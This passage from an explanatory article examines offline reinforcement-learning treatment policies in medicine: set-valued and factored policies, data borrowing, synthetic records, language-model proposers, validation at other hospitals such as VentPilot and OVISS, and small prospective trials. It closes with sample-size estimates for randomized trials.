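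The method's main assumption is that patients with similar records who were treated differently really were similar. But the method looks for situations where the recorded variables do not determine the treatment, and in those situations doctors may have relied on something unrecorded. The team read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the policy and found no reasons for the specific decisions.

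The study checked that patients on different treatments within a region had similar average readings, but allowed differences of up to one standard deviation. If lactate has a standard deviation of 2, one group could average 2 and the other 4, enough to make one treatment look much worse.

### Offering several treatments

A policy can also recommend several treatments and let the doctor choose. A set-valued policy offers every treatment whose estimated value is within a margin *m* of the best:

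$$\Pi(s) = \left\{a : Q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - m\right\}$$

If three treatments have estimated survival rates of 90%, 89% and 84%, allowing any treatment within 2 points of the best means keeping the first two. This avoids ranking treatments when there is too little data to tell which is better.

Allowing either of two treatments also helps with evaluation. Suppose doctors chose the first treatment 40% of the time and the second 35% of the time, and would keep choosing between them in the same proportion. A patient who received either one then has an importance ratio of 1/0.75, or 1.33, instead of the 2.5 for a patient who matches a policy that allows only the first. If this happened at each of 14 decisions, the weight of a matching patient would be 56 instead of about 373,000.

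However, the losses can add up. A doctor who always picks the worst treatment in the set loses up to *m* at each decision, so a margin of 2 points could lower survival by as much as 28 points over 14 decisions. This figure assumes that the Q-values are right. When they are estimated from few records, a dangerous treatment can enter the set because six patients happened to survive on it, just as it can be ranked first by an ordinary policy.

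### Assuming that treatments add up

The usual sepsis grid treats its 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as unrelated options. A patient who received a high fluid dose without a vasopressor therefore provides no direct evidence about the same fluid dose with one. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, connect the options by giving fluids and vasopressors separate values and adding them:

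$$Q(s,[f,v]) = q_F(s,f) + q_V(s,v)$$

This reduces the number of independent values per state from 25 to 9, and the estimate for each fluid level now uses records from all five vasopressor levels. The formula is exact if the treatments act on separate aspects of the patient's condition, their rewards add up, and the policy chooses each dose independently. It can also be exact when these conditions don't all hold.

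Suppose 60% of patients in some state survive with neither treatment, and 70% with either one alone. Almost nobody received both, so the formula adds the two 10-point gains and predicts 80% for the combination. If the treatments reinforce each other and the true figure is 90%, the estimate is too low, but the policy still recommends the best option. If they interfere and the true figure is 55%, the policy recommends the worst of the four options. When drugs are known to counteract each other, Tang and colleagues advise either avoiding the method or adding a separate term for the interaction.

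They tested it in a sepsis simulator where antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation could each be on or off. The assumption was partly false in this simulator, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure. When the recorded treatments were chosen at random, the factored method did better than the ordinary method with fewer than 5,000 simulated patients. With more patients, the ordinary method eventually overtook it, because extra data did not remove the bias from the false assumption. The factored method helped most when the records rarely or never included the best combination of treatments, because it could still estimate that combination's value from its parts.

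On MIMIC-III sepsis records, estimated 48-hour survival was 91.6% with a factored version of BCQ and 90.3% for the doctors. With a standard error of 2.1 points and an effective sample size of 178, that difference means little. The recommendations differed more clearly, with ordinary BCQ almost never suggesting more than 500 mL of fluid and the factored version doing so more often, as the doctors had. The larger doses fit the guidelines for critically ill patients, but this doesn't show that the extra fluid helped.

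### Borrowing from a larger group

When one group of patients has few records, a policy for that group can start from what worked in a larger one. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning Treatment Policies Using Limited Data to Personalize Critical Care* develops one such method, noisy Bayesian policy updates (NBPU). NBPU learns a probability distribution over policies from a well-represented group, then updates it with the smaller group's records. In tests on intensive-care patients receiving intravenous anticoagulants, it did better than existing methods at choosing policies for atypical patients and at predicting how well those policies would perform.

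A simpler calculation for a single drug shows the trade-off in any Bayesian update. Suppose the drug raises survival by 10 points in the large group, and researchers expect its effect to vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points. In the small group, 50 patients give an estimate of −4 points with a standard error of 12. The share of weight that goes to the small group's own data is

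$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 12^2} \approx 0.15$$

and the combined estimate is 0.15 × (−4) + 0.85 × 10, or about +8. This is sensible if the groups are alike, because an estimate from 50 patients is mostly noise. But if the drug really does lower survival by 4 points in the small group, the combined estimate is wrong by 12 points and recommends a harmful drug. Even with 1,000 patients and the same estimate of −4, the combined figure would be only about −1.

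The result depends on the assumed 5-point variation, which can barely be checked using the small group's own data. Assuming a larger variation gives more protection to patients who respond differently, but it means borrowing less information.

### Synthetic patients

Some researchers enlarge a dataset with artificial records. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) trained two generative models on intensive-care records to produce more examples of patients receiving fluids or vasopressors, which were rare in their data.

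A generative model can smooth out noise and fill small gaps between similar patients, but it can't show how patients respond to a treatment that its training records hardly cover. For one of the two models, the procedure draws a treatment and a reward from the records and then generates a next state to go with them. The generated records therefore add no new evidence about whether the treatment led to the reward.

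Synthetic records can also undermine conservative learning. If the penalty is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of records, a treatment with six records has a penalty of 0.20. If a generator turns those six into 600, the penalty falls to 0.02, although the evidence still comes from six patients.

The results don't show whether the synthetic records helped, because the team did not compare training with and without them. Their main measure was agreement with doctors' choices, which reached 83% for a combination of three models. The reinforcement-learning part agreed 80% of the time on its own. However, it identified only 15% of the cases in which doctors gave fluids alone, and about 5% of its fluids-only predictions were correct. Fluids were one of the treatments the synthetic records were supposed to help with.

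### Language models as a source of medical knowledge

Language models have learned from medical texts, so they might supply knowledge that a small dataset lacks. *ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to turn a patient's measurements into short descriptions of severity, response to the last treatment and current risks. A language model with half a billion parameters converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, which a Decision Transformer uses along with the original measurements to choose doses.

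After ten simulated steps on MIMIC-III, the Decision Transformers had a predicted improvement of 8.75 points in a severity score, compared with 2.94 for the best alternative. But each method was scored with its own forecasting model, so the difference may come from the forecasts rather than the treatments. Unlike the other methods, the Decision Transformers also received a target based on how much each test patient actually improved later.

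The tests of individual components raise further doubt. Leaving out any one of the three descriptions reduced the score to between 0.84 and 1.37, but leaving out all three gave 1.53. If every description added useful knowledge, leaving out all three should have lowered the score the most.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) give the language model a larger role and test it more carefully. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict doctors' doses from a written list of a patient's measurements. It proposes eight treatments, and a separate numerical model, trained on patient outcomes, picks one. They also ran the procedure with a small numerical network proposing the treatments instead. The table gives their estimates from fitted Q-evaluation, on a scale from −1 to +1. The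 doctors scored 0.567.

| Source of proposals | One proposal | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without training on doses | 0.308 | Not reported |
| Language model trained on doctors' doses | 0.583 | 0.685 |
| Numerical network trained on doctors' doses | 0.583 | 0.711 |

Without training on doses, the language model did worse than the doctors, and with training it did no better than the numerical network, so its medical knowledge added no measurable value. Pei and colleagues draw the same conclusion and value the language model mainly because clinicians can read its inputs and outputs.

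Proposals that resemble doctors' choices don't guarantee a cautious policy either. If the language model proposes a treatment 5% of the time, that treatment has a 34% chance of appearing among eight proposals. If the numerical model wrongly ranks it first, the policy will recommend it whenever it appears.

A version with 14 billion parameters scored 0.512 without training on doses, much closer to the doctors. The leading language models of 2026 are far more capable than either version and may make better proposals. Researchers would still need patient outcomes to check those proposals, and a small dataset has very few outcomes for rare treatments.

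## What happened when policies met new hospitals or patients?

Hardly any of these policies have been used to treat patients. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 used only past records and two used simulators. The other three were prospective trials, in which the policy helped to treat new patients. These trials covered insulin for type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and exercises for incontinence after prostate surgery. They included 36 patients in total, none in intensive care.

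Other tests fall between a first look at old records and a randomized trial. The table puts them in order, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from the same hospital | The estimated value isn't just luck in the training patients | Whether both sets of records share a bias |
| Records from another hospital | The estimate holds for other patients and other doctors' habits | Whether the hospitals share a bias |
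| Silent running: the policy makes recommendations on live data, but staff don't see them | The recommendations stay sensible when results arrive late or not at all | Whether following them would help |
| Trial without a comparison group | Staff can use the policy, and serious harm isn't very common | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomized trial | Patients do better with the policy than with usual care | Whether the same is true elsewhere |

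The first two tests check whether the estimate of a policy's value is right. Silent running mostly tests stability, because live data are messier than a cleaned dataset. Only a randomized trial can show convincingly that a policy is good. To show that the learning procedure is stable, researchers would have to train a new policy on a second hospital's records and compare its recommendations with the original policy's, rather than only test the finished policy there.

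### The same bias in two hospitals

*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) describes VentAI, which recommends ventilator settings. The researchers developed it on 11,943 periods of ventilation from one database and tested it on 25,086 from another. VentAI's estimated value was 83.3 on the first database and 84.1 on the second, compared with 51.1 for the physicians' care.

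The estimate didn't fall, which is only mildly reassuring because a biased estimate can also stay the same at a new hospital. Suppose following a policy has no effect on survival, and half the patients at a hospital are easy to treat. Of the easy patients, 95% survive, compared with 70% of the difficult ones. Doctors agree with the policy for 80% of the easy patients and 40% of the difficult ones. Survival is then 87% among patients whose treatment matched the policy and 76% among the rest. A second hospital with the same mix of patients, whose doctors agree with the policy at similar rates, will have the same gap of about 10 points.

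VentPilot, a newer ventilator policy published in October 2026, faces this problem. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes the results. The study included 4,296 adults, with 3,002 used for development and the rest for validation, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. The outcome was ventilator-free days, when a patient was alive and breathing without a ventilator. After weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more of these days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

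Moving a policy from Korea to the United States is a harder test than moving it between two versions of MIMIC. The association shrank but didn't disappear, and the drop may be due to chance because the Seoul group was small. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot, but it used the same kind of records.

Azra Bihorac, the clinician who wrote the Nonalgorithmic article and whose group works on these methods, points out that agreement with the algorithm may be more common among patients who are easier to manage. Weighting can correct for this only to the extent that the records capture how hard patients are to manage. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation.

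Bihorac also describes a review of similar methods for heart pumps, which warns that a retrospective record may contain information that nobody had at the time of the decision. For example, a blood test result may be recorded under the time when a nurse drew the sample, even though it came back an hour later. Another hospital's records would probably have the same fault, but silent running would expose it, because the policy would have to make its recommendation before the result arrived.

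### When to start vasopressin

The OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), is the broadest test on other hospitals' records. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. Nobody knows the best time to add it. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy decides whether to start vasopressin.

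The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The test was a little less broad than the number of hospitals suggests, because one database supplied 208 of them but only 910 patients, about four per hospital, while 18 hospitals in the Pittsburgh system supplied 61% of the patients.

The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the external patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73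 to 0.91).

That result depends on the team's modelling choices:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pittsburgh patients | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not significant |

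None of these changes relates to how vasopressin works. An effect that appears only with some time step lengths may still be real, but it is hard to base a treatment rule on it.

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, so a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the whole association. Their figure matches the usual conversion for common outcomes, which takes the square root of the odds ratio. The same conversion gives an E-value of 1.27 for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91. The dataset didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly be strong enough to explain the association.

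The team also ran two checks that should find no association if the analysis was sound. The first tested whether agreement with the policy predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. It didn't, but this is weak evidence against confounding, because very sick patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones. The second tested an arbitrary rule, starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with that rule had no significant association with death (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is stronger evidence against confounding, since sicker patients might well get the drug early, but it can't rule out confounding specific to the learned policy.

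The most detailed criticism is in *OVISS*, a 2025 appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care studies. It notes that the learning method, fitted Q-iteration, did not penalize treatments that doctors had never given to patients in a similar state. The concern is reasonable for a policy that would nearly triple the use of a drug. Conservative learning, which adds such a penalty, would have been an obvious thing to try.

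The appraisal also questions the reward, which gave 1 point for each hour of survival and subtracted 20 for death. Leaving aside discounting and the smaller parts of the reward, a patient who recovers and leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores 24 points, the same as one who dies after 44 hours.

The critic, Hrishee Vaidya, also worked on Frost and colleagues' virtual insulin trial, so the two shouldn't count as independent sources. The Bottom Line still supports testing a policy of this kind on patients if the developers first update the method and a human checks its decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues also call for randomized trials. Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality, but they didn't test individualized timing.

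### The AI Clinician after 2018

The AI Clinician had passed a test on a second database before publication, but critics responded within months. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues questioned its policy in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* Frost and colleagues cite that paper among the early warnings that dividing records into fixed time steps may bias a policy. A year later, Ji and colleagues traced some of the AI Clinician's most aggressive recommendations to a few patients. An average score on new records might not reveal either problem.

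In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician's safety instead of its average value, using four clinical hazards they defined for sepsis treatment. The team included Komorowski and two others from the original project. Checking recommendations against a list of hazards doesn't require estimating what would have happened to each patient, so it avoids most of the problems of off-policy evaluation. But a policy can avoid every listed hazard and still be worse than usual care, and a list can include only the dangers that experts thought of.

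The system's effect also depends on what doctors do with its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 24 patient scenarios. Experts chose 12 of them to vary in whether the AI Clinician's doses resembled those the real doctors had given. The mix matters because doctors are a safeguard only if they reject bad advice more often than good advice.

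Suppose 5% of a policy's recommendations are dangerous. If doctors follow 70% of its recommendations and can't tell which are dangerous, they follow dangerous advice in 3.5% of decisions. If they reject four out of five dangerous recommendations, the figure falls to 1%. A test on past records can't show which of these would happen, because the doctors in those records never saw the policy's advice.

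Clinicians' opinions of such policies have been less favourable than the retrospective estimates. Park and colleagues write that studies with clinicians suggest the recommendations of sepsis policies are "often spurious". A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends treating most outputs of such systems as hypotheses and measuring safety in prospective studies before any of them guides treatment.

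### Three trials, 36 patients

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, type 2 diabetes | 16 | First day against last day | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Brain stimulation, Parkinson's disease | 4 | Constant stimulation in the same patients | 20% to 55% less energy, mostly similar symptoms |
| Exercises, incontinence | 16 | Before against after | Median episodes fell from 7 to 4 a day |

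The insulin trial followed the most thorough preparation. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained their policy on data from 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. The policy learned partly by imitating doctors' doses, which kept its doses within a reasonable range, and partly from a model of how each patient's glucose would respond.

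Before the trial, the team compared the policy with 15 physicians on 40 past cases, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The policy's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. The team also simulated noisy and missing data, then had endocrinologists judge the policy's recommendations at the bedside of 20 patients. These steps tested whether the doses looked right to experts but did not test whether patients did better on them.

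In the trial, 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by the policy, and physicians accepted 90.2% of its recommendations. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last. Time below the range barely changed (1.2% and 1.3%), and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

These are good results, but the trial had no comparison group. The patients had been admitted to get their glucose under control, and with hospital meals and close attention from specialists, it would probably have improved under ordinary care too. The absence of severe episodes among 16 patients is also limited evidence of safety. Even if 17% of patients treated this way had a severe episode, a group of that size would have none about one time in twenty. The trial took place at one of the two hospitals that had supplied the training data, so it tested the policy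 on new patients but not at a new hospital.

The Parkinson's trial had the best comparison. The brain stimulators approved in the United States at the time delivered pulses of constant strength, which drained the battery and could cause side effects. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained policies to adjust the strength in response to brain signals. They tested the policies on four patients at monthly visits, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, with a session of constant stimulation between any two sessions that used a learned policy. Comparing patients with themselves removes lasting differences between patients, such as age or severity of disease, which are a major source of confounding in hospital records.

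The energy saving was statistically significant in all four patients. The evidence that symptoms were no worse is weaker, because it comes from tests that mostly found no significant difference, and with so few sessions they could easily miss a real one. To show that a treatment is not inferior, researchers need to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then rule it out. The learned policies ran for about 15 hours in total, so the trial can't show how they would perform over months of use at home.

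Gao and colleagues had two advantages that an intensive-care team lacks. They could retrain on each patient's own data between visits, using one month's results to correct a poor policy the next month. They could also check off-policy estimates against results from the clinic, and did so for the values of six policies per patient. A model fitted to the patient's data generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did. The test was small, but almost nobody else in this field has been able to run one.

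This trial also shows some of what regulators require. It ran under an investigational device exemption from the US Food and Drug Administration, which allows researchers to study an unapproved device in patients. An ethics board approved the protocol, and clinical experts closely supervised every session. Responsibility is less settled for software that advises doctors. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 246 articles, lists legal accountability for autonomous decision support among the unsolved problems.

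The incontinence trial had a much smaller training set than the insulin trial. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, learned a policy from the bladder diaries of 150 men. They had aimed for more than 10,000 recorded visits to the toilet, but the minimum three-day diary from each man would supply about 3,600 at their own figure of eight visits a day. The policy adjusted exercises, fluid intake and toilet timing through an app, within fixed safety limits, and passed uncertain cases to a clinician. Its reward scored whether patients kept to the programme and penalised abrupt changes, but did not directly target long-term recovery.

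Sixteen other men then used the app for three months. Their median leakage in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 grams to 3.5, and they had fewer daily episodes. But incontinence after this operation typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so many of the men would have improved anyway. Fan and colleagues call their findings exploratory and don't claim that the policy caused the improvement.

### How large would a randomized trial have to be?

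A randomized trial would remove confounding, because chance would decide who gets the policy. The number of patients it needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from $p_0$ to $p_1$ at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two groups needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,\right]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

patients. The table applies this formula to three of the retrospective estimates, as if each were correct.

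| Estimate | Mortality, usual care | Mortality, policy | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | 18% | 2% | About 100 |
| OVISS | 41% | 36% | About 3,000 |
| Michigan diuretic policy, all patients | 6.2% | 5.7% | About 70,000 |
| Michigan diuretic policy, disputed states only | 3.8% | 2.2% | About 3,600 |

If the AI Clinician were as good as estimated, a trial could have shown it with fewer patients than many hospital wards see in a month. The OVISS row overstates the difference a trial would find, because its odds ratio compares care that matched the policy with care that didn't. A trial would compare the policy with usual care, which already matches it some of the time.

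The effect is even smaller when doctors can ignore the policy. If they follow only half of the recommendations that would change a patient's treatment, the benefit roughly halves and the trial needs about four times as many patients. For OVISS, that would mean about 12,000 patients instead of 3,000.

The diuretic policy defers to doctors or agrees with their usual choice in 58 of its 60 states, so a trial that included everyone would mostly compare patients who receive the same treatment. A trial that randomized patients only when they reached one of the other two states would need about a twentieth as many. Roughly a third of the 2019 test stays included such a state, so a hospital with the same number of admissions could enrol 3,600 patients in under two years.
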